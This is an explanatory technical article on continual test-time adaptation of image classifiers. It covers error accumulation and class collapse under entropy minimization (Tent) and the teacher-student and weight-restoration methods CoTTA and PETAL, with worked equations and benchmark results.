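# Error accumulation and collapse in continual test-time adaptation

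## What it means for a deployed classifier to keep training itself

Test-time adaptation updates a trained machine-learning model during use, using only the unlabelled inputs it receives. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. These classifiers are trained on labelled photographs, most of them clear. Their accuracy drops, often steeply, when they are deployed in a car or a hospital where fog, a dirty lens or a different scanner changes how the pictures look. Continual test-time adaptation is the harder version of the problem, in which conditions keep changing and no signal marks the change. A model that adjusted itself would spare its operator the work of collecting and labelling new data whenever conditions changed. Over long streams of inputs, however, many of these models become less accurate than the original model, and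 some stop predicting most of their classes.

### Predict, then update

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) introduced the form of the problem that became standard. At step t in a stream of data, the model receives inputs xₜ, predicts their labels immediately using its current weights θₜ, and then updates the weights to θₜ₊₁. It has no access to the original training data or the rest of the stream, and its score is the accuracy of the predictions it makes along the way. The main motivation was driving, where the weather may shift slowly from sun to rain, but leaving a tunnel can overexpose a car's camera instantly.

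A survey of the field as it now stands, by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, writes the update in one line:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇L(xₜ; θₜ), starting from the source weights θ₀

Here L is the loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. Without labels, the method has to compute L from the model's own outputs. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate α scales the step the weights take in the opposite direction. The source model is the model before adaptation, with weights θ₀, and is the baseline that adaptation has to improve on.

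The survey covers only covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the right answer for each input stays the same (a car in fog is still a car). It also assumes a closed set, where every test image belongs to a class the model was trained on. Under its definition, the weights keep updating "with no model reset whatsoever", although the survey also covers methods that return some weights to their source values. Most of the literature is about images, but *CTTA-T* (2025) applies the same setting to text classifiers.

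The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model predicts the first class. Inputs come in batches, commonly of 64 images on the larger benchmarks. In one step, the model makes predictions for one batch and is then updated once.

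### ImageNet-C

Researchers test an adapting model on shifted images whose true labels they know but withhold from the model. They usually use ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced this dataset, which applies 15 corruption algorithms to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. For example, Gaussian noise imitates low light, motion blur imitates a fast-moving camera, and frost imitates ice crystals on a lens. Each corruption has five severity levels, so there are 75 corrupted versions of each image. Smaller editions include CIFAR-10-C, which has ten classes.

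ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, classifies 76.1% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, but its accuracy averages only 39.2% over all of ImageNet-C, according to Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. Continual tests mostly use only the top severity and present the 15 corruptions one after another. In that setting, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) measured an accuracy of 18.0% in *RDumb*.

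Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the benchmark for fixed models and asked that nobody train on its images. Schneider and colleagues objected that this rule understates what a deployed system could do. A car's camera in a hailstorm records the same corruption in thousands of consecutive frames, so a test that treats each frame as the first ignores information the system could use. Following this reasoning, test-time adaptation departs from the rule by learning from the corrupted images, but it never uses their labels.

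### Batch normalization, and two ways to adapt it

Much of that usable information sits in one kind of layer. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to speed up training. Inside a network every image gives rise to a large set of intermediate numbers, the activations, grouped into channels. For each channel the layer takes the activations x across the batch, computes their mean μ and variance σ², and passes on

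y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the scale γ and shift β are weights that the network learns. During training, then, the output for one image depends partly on the other images in its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy did not want that in use. Once training was over they fixed μ and σ² at values estimated from the training set, so that the same picture would always get the same answer.

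Fixed values go wrong when the inputs change. Say a channel had mean 0 and variance 1 in training, and fog lifts every activation by 3. The layer still subtracts 0, and the layers after it receive numbers centred on 3 when they learned to work with numbers centred on 0. Recomputing μ from the foggy batch removes the offset at once. Schneider and colleagues did this for ResNet-50 across ImageNet-C, with no labels and no gradients, and accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. Estimates from small batches are unreliable, so for those they blended the training mean μₛ with the test mean μₜ from n images:

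μ = N/(N+n) · μₛ + n/(N+n) · μₜ

with N setting how much the old value counts, and the same blend for the variance. With only eight images at a time, the model still reached 48.6%. (The trick needs batch normalization. Many newer networks, vision transformers among them, normalize within each single image and have no batch statistics to correct.)

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) recomputes the statistics in the same way, then also trains γ and β by gradient descent on an objective that rewards confident predictions. These weights make up less than 1% of the network. The recomputed statistics help with the current batch, but γ and β are updated after the model has made its predictions, so their new values take effect only with the next batch.

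That difference in timing makes long-run failure possible. If an unusual batch produces poor statistics, only its own predictions suffer, because the next batch starts afresh. Some implementations instead keep a running average, μ ← (1−λ)μ + λμₜ, so a bad batch affects later ones, but its share shrinks by the factor 1−λ at every step. Neither calculation uses the model's predictions. Gradient training does, so the predictions on one batch determine the weights that produce the predictions on the next, and nothing in the update rule makes an old mistake fade.

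Press and colleagues compared recomputing the normalization statistics alone with Tent, which also trains γ and β. They used CCC, a benchmark of 7.5-million-image streams in which the corruptions change gradually. On its easiest streams, the unadapted ResNet-50 averaged 34.1% accuracy. Recomputing the statistics raised this to 42.6%, but Tent finished at 3.9%. Since recomputing the statistics was safe over the whole stream, the harm came from training γ and β.

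### Error accumulation and forgetting

In self-training, confirmation bias occurs when training on a wrong pseudo-label (a model's prediction used as the target) makes the model more confident in the same mistake. For example, a two-class model might give a blurred picture of a wolf a probability of 0.55 for "dog" and 0.45 for "wolf". Without the true label, a self-training method may use "dog" as the target. Under the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the target), the gradient for each logit is that class's probability, minus 1 for the target class. A gradient descent step of size 0.5, taken directly on the two logits, raises the probability of "dog" to about 0.66. With the true label as the target, a step of the same size would have lowered it to about 0.41.

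In a real network, the step changes weights that all images share, so the model also becomes more likely to label other wolves "dog", and their pseudo-labels get worse. Error accumulation is the build-up of harmful weight changes when each update relies on a model already altered by earlier mistakes.

Error accumulation is a risk, but it need not happen on every stream. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested Tent on 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C, cycling among six corruptions at the highest severity without a reset. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, accuracy on it had risen from 74.37% to 76.37%. Accuracy on motion blur held steady. But 256 batches is a short run for a deployed system. A CCC stream has about 117,000 batches of 64 images, with 1,000 classes for the model to confuse, compared with ten in CIFAR-10-C.

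Forgetting is a separate problem, which Wang, Fink and colleagues listed as a second cause of decline in 2022. The adapted model loses abilities that the source model had, such as classifying certain inputs correctly. This can happen even when every label is correct. For example, a model that trained for long enough on foggy pictures alone could get worse at clear ones. Maharana and colleagues point out that the word has a special sense here. In ordinary continual learning, a network forgets earlier tasks in its training sequence, while in this setting the main worry is losing the general competence that the source model had before deployment.

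Error accumulation and forgetting also call for different measurements. Accuracy on the current part of the stream is a poor measure of forgetting, so *SloMo-Fast* (2025) re-evaluates the model on a validation set from the initial domain after each adaptation step, over 15 consecutive shifts. In practice, the two problems make each other worse. As the weights drift and the model loses useful general features, its pseudo-labels get noisier, and training on them makes the weights drift further. Both problems change the same weights, and it is impossible to tell from a falling accuracy curve which came first.

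### Two meanings of collapse

Researchers use "collapse" for different end states. Press and colleagues apply it to any model whose accuracy has fallen below that of the pretrained model without adaptation. This threshold matters to an operator because past that point it would have been better to switch adaptation off. Whether a model has crossed it depends on when accuracy is measured. In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) ran a method called RoTTA through the CIFAR-10-C test set 20 times. RoTTA beat the pretrained model for the first few passes and then fell behind it, so a test that ended during those early passes would have recorded a success.

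The same paper gives a formal definition of a different kind. Write Yₜ for the true label at step t and Ŷₜ for the predicted one. By Definition 1, a model has collapsed from step τ if there is some non-empty set of classes S such that

Pr(Yₜ ∈ S) > 0, while Pr(Ŷₜ ∈ S) → 0 as t → τ

A model has collapsed when it has almost stopped predicting some classes that still occur in the stream. The classes must still occur because a model that never predicts "snowplough" makes no error if the stream contains no snowploughs. Hoang and colleagues regard collapse as irrecoverable unless every weight is returned to θ₀. More recently, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) use "model collapse" similarly in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, to mean predicting only a few classes for all inputs.

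A model can meet one definition without meeting the other. For example, a test set might have 250 images from each of four classes, and the source model might get 400 of the 1,000 right. Adapted model A still predicts each class 250 times but gets fewer than 400 images right. Adapted model B gets 600 right, 200 from each of three classes, but never predicts the fourth.

| Model | Correct out of 1,000 | Predictions of the fourth class | Accuracy below source | An occurring class has vanished |
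|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 400 | 250 | – | no |
| Adapted A | 300 | 250 | yes | no |
| Adapted B | 600 | 0 | no | yes |

If these proportions persist, A has collapsed only in the sense of Press and colleagues, and B only in the sense of Hoang and colleagues. "Collapse" is best kept for accuracy below the source model's, and "class collapse" for vanished classes. The two coincide when enough classes vanish. For example, a model that predicts only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 equally common classes cannot exceed 1% accuracy, which nearly any source model beats. This overlap probably explains some of the loose usage. *CTTA-T* even treats "error accumulation" and "collapse" as synonyms, although the first is the process and the second is its result.

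### Why an operator may not notice

Researchers can track a model's accuracy as it adapts because they have the labels. Operators usually have no labels, since if they did, they would have little reason to adapt the model without them. A collapsing model still returns an answer for every input, and if its training objective rewards confidence, those answers may look more certain as they get worse.

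The obvious substitutes for measuring accuracy all have flaws. Counting how often each class is predicted would reveal the problem with model B in the table but not with model A. A lopsided count can also be correct, since a real camera may see one class for minutes at a time. Running the source model alongside the adapted one shows how often they disagree, but not which is right. The size of the weights doesn't give early warning either. In Press and colleagues' experiments, it grew sharply only after accuracy had already collapsed. Hoang and colleagues note that the error rate central to their theory can't be computed without true labels, so their method monitors drift from the source model instead.

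Some newer work tries to estimate the damage directly. In *AETTA*, Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024) point out that older accuracy estimators need labelled data or a retrained model. Their method switches off random parts of the network and counts how often the prediction changes. Across six adaptation methods, its estimates were on average 19.8 percentage points more accurate than those of four baselines. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes an alarm that needs no labels to run and uses sequential testing to check the stream as it arrives. It detects collapse not much later than a version that has labels, though the paper acknowledges that even this delay may be too long where late detection is harmful. The alarm also depends on an assumption about the quantity it uses in place of the true loss, and checking that assumption still requires a labelled stream.

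## Entropy minimization and the short tests it passed (2020–2021)

Tent (Wang et al., 2020) trains a classifier to be more confident in its own predictions, and many later methods build on it. It set records in its first tests, but in those tests the model was reset to its source weights too often for slow damage to build up.

### What Tent minimizes

Tent's loss is the Shannon entropy of a prediction,

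H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k and log is the natural logarithm. H is 0 when one class has all the probability. It is largest when the model spreads its probability evenly, which gives about 6.9 for 1,000 classes. The formula contains no label, so a model can compute its entropy on any input.

For each batch, Tent recomputes the normalization statistics, makes predictions and averages their entropies. It then takes one gradient step on the scales γ and shifts β, with a learning rate of 0.00025 on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues set no stopping point, so adaptation continues "as long as there is test data".

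Training all the weights never improved on the source model. Training only the last layer could raise accuracy at first, but accuracy fell with further training. This was an early sign that more entropy minimization can reduce accuracy.

Updating only γ and β, Tent reached 56.0% accuracy over all corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C. Recomputing the statistics without any training gave 50.1%, and the best result from robust training, which prepares a network for corruption in advance, was 52.6%. An offline version of Tent, which adapted to the test images before making predictions, reached 57.7%. Tent's results were records in 2020.

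Much of Tent's improvement came from recomputing the normalization statistics, a step that involves no feedback from the model's predictions. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, this step cut the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%, and entropy training cut it further to 14.3%. Tent also failed on some tests from the start. When a model trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. It also brought no improvement on two newly collected test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whose pictures differ from the originals in natural ways.

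### Are confident predictions right?

Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions tend to be right. On CIFAR-100-C, predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and stronger corruption raised both the entropy and the true loss. Adaptation lowered both in most of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. But the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22, so the fall in entropy was a poor guide to how much the model had improved.

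The argument also has a gap. A fixed model tends to be right more often on the pictures it is more confident about, but it doesn't follow that making the model more confident about a particular picture makes it more likely to be right about that picture.

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested the rationale by removing the confident, correct predictions. They split ImageNet-C images with moderate Gaussian noise into one set for adaptation and one for evaluation, then removed every image from the adaptation set that the source model classified correctly. These images made up 45% of the set and had an average entropy of 1.85, against 2.84 for the whole set. Tent still raised accuracy on the evaluation set by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 when nothing was removed. When they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses, the gain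 was still 7.88 points.

Tent's early gains therefore depend much less on correct predictions than its rationale implies. Press and colleagues attribute both the gains and the decline many steps later to changes in how the network groups images internally.

### One update on one prediction

The effect of a step on a single prediction follows from the gradient of H with respect to each logit zₖ. The chain rule needs two derivatives:

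∂H/∂pⱼ = −(log pⱼ + 1)

∂pⱼ/∂zₖ = pₖ(1 − pₖ) if j = k, and −pⱼpₖ otherwise

Multiplying them and summing over j gives

∂H/∂zₖ = −pₖ (log pₖ + H)

because the terms that come from the +1 cancel when the probabilities sum to one. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises a logit when pₖ is greater than e^(−H) and lowers it when pₖ is smaller. The leading class is always above this threshold unless all the classes with any probability are tied. Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, prove that the top logit rises the most, and *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (2023) derives the matching result for the largest probability.

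For example, suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.898 and the threshold is 0.407, so only the first logit rises. The table shows a descent step of size 1, taken directly on the logits.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Gradient on the logit | −0.232 | +0.092 | +0.140 |
| Probability after | 0.677 | 0.245 | 0.078 |

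The entropy falls to 0.807. The calculation does not use the true class, so the step is the same whether or not class 1 is correct. If class 1 is correct, the model has improved. If the picture belongs to class 2, the probability of the right answer has dropped from 0.300 to 0.245, whereas a step of the same size with the true label would have raised it to 0.590. This single update shows confirmation bias, and if the same picture came back, the model would start from 0.677 for the wrong class and another step would push that probability higher.

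Tent doesn't explicitly assign pseudo-labels, but minimizing entropy has a similar effect. If class 1 had been the pseudo-label, the same step with the usual cross-entropy loss would have raised its probability to 0.741. Minimizing entropy also raises that probability, but by less in this case.

The entropy gradient shrinks as the model becomes certain. At probabilities of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, the gradient on the top logit is only −0.052. Entropy minimization therefore does little to reinforce a confident mistake further, but it doesn't correct the mistake either. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) treated this as a weakness and proposed losses that keep training on confident predictions. Those losses have no lower limit, so the model must be designed to keep the logits from growing without bound.

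The step in the table acts on the logits of one image, while Tent changes the weights γ and β, which all images share. A Tent step can therefore strengthen a wrong answer on one image and still help with others, so the experiment in *The Entropy Enigma* doesn't contradict the table.

### The same answer for every picture

Wang and colleagues knew that minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the most likely class. To prevent this, they optimized shared weights over a batch of predictions. The model then cannot adjust its prediction for each image separately, but it can still reach another trivial solution by giving every image the same confident label.

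Changing only the weights that Tent trains can make a model give the same output for every image. If every γ is 0, each normalization channel always outputs its β, and large values of β can then give one class almost all the probability. *ZeroSiam* (2025) lists such constant outputs among the collapsed solutions that entropy minimization can reach.

A batch of two cats and two dogs shows how little the loss distinguishes between good and bad outcomes:

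| Predictions | Mean entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right class at 0.8 for every picture | 0.50 | 100% |
| Right class at 1 for every picture | 0 | 100% |
| "Cat" at 1 for every picture | 0 | 50% |
| Wrong class at 1 for every picture | 0 | 0% |

Confidently calling everything a cat gives entropy as low as a perfect answer does, and lower than four correct but hesitant answers do. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) notes more generally that different labelings can reach the same near-zero entropy, so low entropy alone does not identify the correct classifier.

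The loss permits class collapse, and a small initial bias can be enough to start it. Suppose the model sees pictures of two cats and two dogs and mistakes one of the dogs for a cat. It gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 on three pictures and 0.2 on the fourth. Suppose also that it trains only one weight, which is added to the "cat" logit of every picture. Each of the three "cat" predictions pushes that weight up with a gradient of 0.222, and the "dog" prediction pushes it down by the same amount, so the weight rises. After one step of size 1 on the mean entropy, the probability of "cat" on the correctly recognized dog rises from 0.200 to 0.218. After about a dozen more steps on the same four pictures, the model calls all of them cats, and accuracy falls from 75% to 50%.

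Real networks have many more weights to adjust, but Kang and Guo describe a similar process in vision–language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. Corruption makes the internal features of different pictures more alike, which biases the predictions towards the same few classes. They prove that if every picture in a batch has the same most probable class, the average probability of that class is at least e^(−L), where L is the mean entropy, so reducing L to 0.1 makes the average at least 0.90. An ordinary mixed batch doesn't meet this condition, because the most probable class varies from picture to picture. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) also connects collapse to biased predictions before adaptation, in networks trained on hospital images and on ImageNet.

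In 2020, SHOT, a method that adapts over several passes through the data, had already partly addressed this problem by combining entropy minimization with a term that rewards variety across predictions. That term penalizes a model for labeling everything a cat, but not for swapping cats and dogs. Wang and colleagues deliberately used entropy as the only loss.

### Tests that restarted the model

The early ImageNet-C tests were too short for this process to develop far. As Press and colleagues explain in *RDumb*, researchers adapted the model to each corruption and severity separately, starting from the pretrained weights each time. A run over 50,000 images in batches of 64 has about 780 updates, and any harm done in one run did not carry over to the next. The 75 separate runs therefore did not show how a model would perform in one continuous run 75 times as long.

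Wang and colleagues trained for longer on one task, adapting a model from house numbers to handwritten digits. The error fell from 10.0% after one pass through the test set to 6.5% after 100 passes. But the task had only ten classes and a single, unchanging condition, so the result gave no evidence about a stream that moves from one condition to another.

Restarting also requires information the method wouldn't have in use, namely when the corruption changes. *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation* (2023) calls the restarted version "TENT-Online" and says it relies on an impractical oracle. Without restarts, Tent's error on CIFAR-100-C rose from 37.5% on the first corruption to 96.9% on the fifteenth.

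Short tests can rank methods wrongly. *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* (2022) found that Tent performed better than CoTTA, a method designed for changing streams, in short experiments but worse in long ones. It also found that Tent was very sensitive to its learning rate. The long experiments did not include lower rates, so part of the gap may come from tuning.

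Restarts don't always prevent collapse. *STAG* (2024) reports experiments in which Tent adapted a vision transformer to one fixed corruption at a time, at the highest severity. Accuracy rose from 9.5% to 42.1% on Gaussian noise but fell from 6.7% to 1.3% on shot noise, a similar corruption. Kang and Guo restarted adaptation at every change of corruption in their main tests and still saw collapse in nearly every vision–language model they tried. The good results of 2020 came mostly from convolutional networks with batch normalization, for which 780 updates were usually too few to do visible harm.

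### Episodic resetting

Tent also has an "episodic" mode, which returns the model to its source weights after each sample or batch. Wang and colleagues used it for labelling every pixel of a street scene, where one picture supplies a whole batch of predictions. Ten updates on a single picture in effect fitted a separate model to that picture. (The term has since acquired another meaning: Kang and Guo use "episodic" for a restart at each change of corruption.)

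*MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) applied entropy minimization to one picture at a time. MEMO makes several altered copies of the picture, typically 64 for ResNet-50, and averages the model's predictions on them. It then updates all the weights with one gradient step to lower the entropy of that average, and classifies the original picture. It resets the weights to their source values before the next picture. Minimizing the entropy of the average pushes the predictions to agree across copies. If the model predicts "cat" with certainty for half the copies and "dog" with certainty for the other half, each prediction has zero entropy, but their average has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

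Episodic adaptation solves a different problem from continual adaptation. It tries to get the best answer for the current input, and a bad update can affect only that input. This prevents errors from accumulating, but also prevents the model from building on anything useful it learns about current conditions. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of resetting by running Tent with and without it on ImageNet-C. They used mean corruption error, which divides a model's errors by those of an older network; lower is better. The unadapted ResNet-50 scored 76.7. Tent scored 54.4 when it kept its updates and 64.7 when it reset after every batch of 64, so resetting lost nearly half of the improvement. MEMO scored 69.9 using only one image at a time, but took almost a second per image, about 39 times as long as adjusting the normalization statistics alone.

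Zhang and colleagues also let MEMO keep its updates from one image to the next. In these preliminary experiments, it tended to predict the same label with maximal confidence for every input. They suggested that training only the normalization weights, as Tent does, or penalizing large departures from the pretrained model might prevent this.

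## CoTTA: an averaged teacher and random restoration of source weights (2022)

In 2022 Wang, Fink and colleagues ran Tent over a sequence of corruptions without resetting it, and found that it got worse as the stream went on. Their method, CoTTA, also keeps its updates, and it trains every weight in the network. To guard against this decline, it takes pseudo-labels from a second, slowly changing copy of the model and resets a few randomly chosen weights to their source values at every step.

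### Tent without restarts

Wang and colleagues used the usual corruption datasets at the highest severity, but carried the model's weights over from each of the 15 corruptions to the next. With 10,000 images per corruption, a run on CIFAR-10-C or CIFAR-100-C covers 150,000 images. They don't give a batch size for these runs in the main text. At 64 images per batch, a run would have about 2,350 updates, a fiftieth as many as on a CCC stream.

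On CIFAR-100-C, Tent's error rose from 37.2% on the first corruption, Gaussian noise, to 90.4% on the last, JPEG compression. Some corruptions are harder than others, but a model that only recomputes its normalization statistics had an error of 42.1% on the first corruption and 41.2% on the last. Tent did worse than the unadapted source model on every corruption from the sixth onwards.

The decline on CIFAR-10-C was milder. Tent had lower error than the recomputed statistics on the first three corruptions but higher error on most of the rest, so its average error (20.7%) was slightly above theirs (20.4%). When Wang and colleagues reset Tent at the start of each corruption, which requires knowing where each one begins, its error was 18.6%.

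They also ran a longer test, in which a model trained on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset had to label every pixel in 400 pictures taken in fog, then 400 at night, 400 in rain and 400 in snow. The cycle ran ten times with a batch size of one, for a total of 16,000 updates. The score was mean intersection over union, which is the area where the prediction and the truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, computed for each class and then averaged. The source model scored 69.1% in fog and 40.3% at night. Tent nearly matched it in the first round, with 69.0% and 40.2%, but fell to 61.8% and 29.8% by the tenth. The pictures were the same in every round, so the fall was not due to harder inputs. Wang and colleagues attribute Tent's poor result partly to the network, a transformer with only one batch normalization layer.

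### One step of CoTTA

CoTTA works with three copies of the network, which all start from the source weights θ₀. The source copy never changes, the student learns by gradient descent, and the teacher is a running average of the student. For each batch:

1. The teacher predicts the labels. CoTTA gives these predictions as its output and also uses the teacher to make targets for the student.
2. The student takes one gradient step towards the targets.
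3. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.
4. A random selection of the student's weights returns to source values.

The third step is an exponential moving average,

θ_teacher ← βθ_teacher + (1−β)θ_student

where β is usually 0.999. If one of the student's weights jumps by 1 and stays there, the teacher's copy of it has moved by 0.001 after one step and by 0.63 after 1,000 steps. A bad batch that disturbs the student for only a few steps therefore hardly changes the teacher. Wang and colleagues took the idea from semi-supervised learning, where an averaged model is often more accurate than the latest one.

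Averaging protects the teacher less when updates keep moving the student's weights in the same direction. The starting weights θ₀ make up 37% of the teacher's average after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. Any other source values in the average come from the student, which has either kept or regained them. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, conclude that an averaged teacher delays error accumulation but doesn't prevent it.

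If the source model's confidence in its prediction for a picture is below a threshold, CoTTA's teacher classifies 32 randomly altered copies of the picture, with changes such as blur, noise, different colours or a horizontal flip, and the target is the mean of its predictions. Otherwise the target is the teacher's prediction for the original picture. CoTTA treats low confidence as a sign that the picture is far from the training data. Wang and colleagues added the threshold because altering pictures that the source model already handles well sometimes made the results worse.

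*SoTTA* (2023) describes CoTTA's guideline as setting the threshold at the 5% quantile of the source model's confidence on source data. This gives 0.92 on CIFAR-10-C, 0.72 on CIFAR-100-C and 0.1 on ImageNet-C.

The student's loss is the cross-entropy between its prediction p and the target q,

L = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

Replacing q with the student's own prediction turns this into Tent's entropy. The gradient on each of the student's logits is pₖ − qₖ, so the student moves towards the teacher and stops when they agree. Suppose the student gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A step of size 1, taken directly on the logits, lowers the student's top probability from 0.600 to 0.557, whereas an entropy step of the same size would raise it to 0.677. The student can therefore become less confident when the teacher is less sure, but if the teacher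 is confidently wrong, the student learns the mistake.

### Restoring weights at random

Better pseudo-labels will still sometimes be wrong, and Wang and colleagues worried that a model might not recover after a run of hard pictures, even once the pictures became easy again. Their answer was to restore single weights at random. After each gradient step, every weight W in the student has a small probability p of returning to its source value W₀:

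W ← M · W₀ + (1 − M) · W, where M is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

The draws are independent, so a weight goes n steps without restoration with probability (1−p)ⁿ, and the mean gap between restorations is 1/p steps. At p = 0.001 the mean gap is 1,000 steps, but about 37% of weights go at least 1,000 steps without being restored.

| Steps | Weights not yet restored, p = 0.001 | Weights not yet restored, p = 0.01 |
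|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.004% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | practically none |

Papers report different values for the restoration probability p. Wang and colleagues give p = 0.01 for all their experiments. Brahma and Rai (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation*, say they use CoTTA's values, but list 0.01 for the two CIFAR datasets and 0.001 for ImageNet-C. *DELTA* (2023) lists the same two values, while *SoTTA* gives only 0.01. CoTTA may therefore restore weights ten times as often in one paper's ImageNet-C comparison as in another's.

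A simple model shows what the rate controls. Suppose self-training pushes a weight away from its source value by the same small amount g at every step. Without restoration, the weight is 10,000g away after 10,000 steps. With restoration, its expected distance d changes at each step according to

d ← (1 − p)(d + g)

and levels off at g(1−p)/p, which is 999g for p = 0.001 and 99g for p = 0.01. Restoration therefore puts a limit on steady drift, and a higher rate means a tighter limit. The same limit applies to useful changes. In a real network the pushes also vary, and they may grow as the pseudo-labels get worse, so a model can still become inaccurate before restoration halts the drift.

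Restoring source weights in the student changes CoTTA's predictions only slowly. The predictions come from the teacher, and at β = 0.999 each update moves the teacher's weights a thousandth of the way toward the student's.

Wang and colleagues say restoration makes it safe to train all the weights, which had not worked for Tent. CoTTA also doesn't depend on batch normalization layers, so it can adapt transformers that have few or none.

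### What CoTTA achieved in its first tests

CoTTA had the lowest average error of the methods Wang and colleagues compared in 2022. The table gives their figures in per cent. In the "gradual" test, the severity of each corruption rises and falls in steps, and one type of corruption gives way to the next only at the lowest severity.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C, gradual |
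|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5 | 46.4 | 82.4 | 24.8 |
| Recomputed statistics | 20.4 | 35.4 | 72.1 | 13.7 |
| Tent, no restart | 20.7 | 60.9 | 66.5 | 30.7 |
| CoTTA | 16.2 | 32.5 | 63.0 | 10.4 |

The last two columns are averages over ten orders of the corruptions. In the gradual test, Tent did worse than the source model even though the images were easier on average. That stream is also longer, with 131 combinations of corruption and severity by Brahma and Rai's count, or about 1.3 million images if each combination used all 10,000. On ImageNet-C, Tent still beat the source model comfortably and showed little sign of the collapse seen on later, longer streams.

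On the street scenes, CoTTA scored 70.9% in fog in the first round and 70.8% in the tenth. Its average over all conditions was 58.6%, compared with 56.7% for the source model. This is the best evidence of stability among the 2022 results, because the scores barely changed over ten rounds of the same images.

Wang and colleagues added the parts of CoTTA one at a time on CIFAR-10-C. Replacing Tent with the averaged teacher cut the error from 20.7% to 18.3%. Averaging predictions over altered copies of each image then cut it to 17.4%, and random restoration cut it to 16.2%. The first gain is hard to attribute to the averaged teacher alone, because CoTTA also uses a different loss from Tent and trains many more weights.

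Restoration made little difference on the first three corruptions and slightly raised the error on two of them. It lowered the error on all 12 that followed, for example from 13.6% to 10.6% on contrast changes, the twelfth corruption. Wang and colleagues designed the averaged predictions to reduce wrong pseudo-labels and restoration to prevent forgetting. However, restoration could have lowered the error in either way, because returning weights to their source values can bring back lost abilities and also undo the effects of training on wrong labels.

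Later tests were less favourable. On a CCC stream with batches of 64, Sójka and colleagues measured 8.3% accuracy for CoTTA and 16.8% for the source model.

In *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, Lee, Das and colleagues (2023) compared CoTTA with their own method and found that CoTTA was also sensitive to its confidence threshold. With the original network and threshold, CoTTA's error on CIFAR-10-C was 31.3%, well below Tent's 56.0%. With the same threshold but a different network, WideResNet-40, its error was 76.0%, and choosing a new threshold by the published procedure raised it to 83.2%. On that network, Tent's error was 45.8% and the unadapted model's was 18.3%. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the published thresholds even with the original networks. This is a serious weakness for an operator, who would normally need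 labels to find out that a threshold is wrong.

CoTTA also uses much more memory and time than Tent. For image classification, Lee and colleagues reported 36,442 megabytes for CoTTA and 556 for Tent, and times of 379 and 18 milliseconds. Much of the extra time is spent processing the 32 altered copies. Sójka and colleagues used one copy instead of 32 in their long runs, after checking that this made no notable difference to the results.

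### PETAL: choosing which weights to restore

CoTTA restores weights at random, regardless of what they do. *Exploring Test-Time Adaptation for Object Detection in Continually Changing Environments* (2024) argues that this may erase knowledge the model needs for current conditions. Brahma and Rai had already tried to avoid this with PETAL, which keeps CoTTA's teacher and student but restores the weights that matter least for the current batch.

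PETAL measures importance by the Fisher information, which it approximates for each weight by the square of the loss gradient:

Fᵢ = (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

Fᵢ is close to zero if a small change in the weight would barely affect the loss on this batch. At each step, PETAL ranks the student's weights by Fᵢ and restores the lowest 3% on the CIFAR datasets, or the lowest 0.3% on ImageNet-C. Brahma and Rai chose these percentages using four corruptions that were not part of the test.

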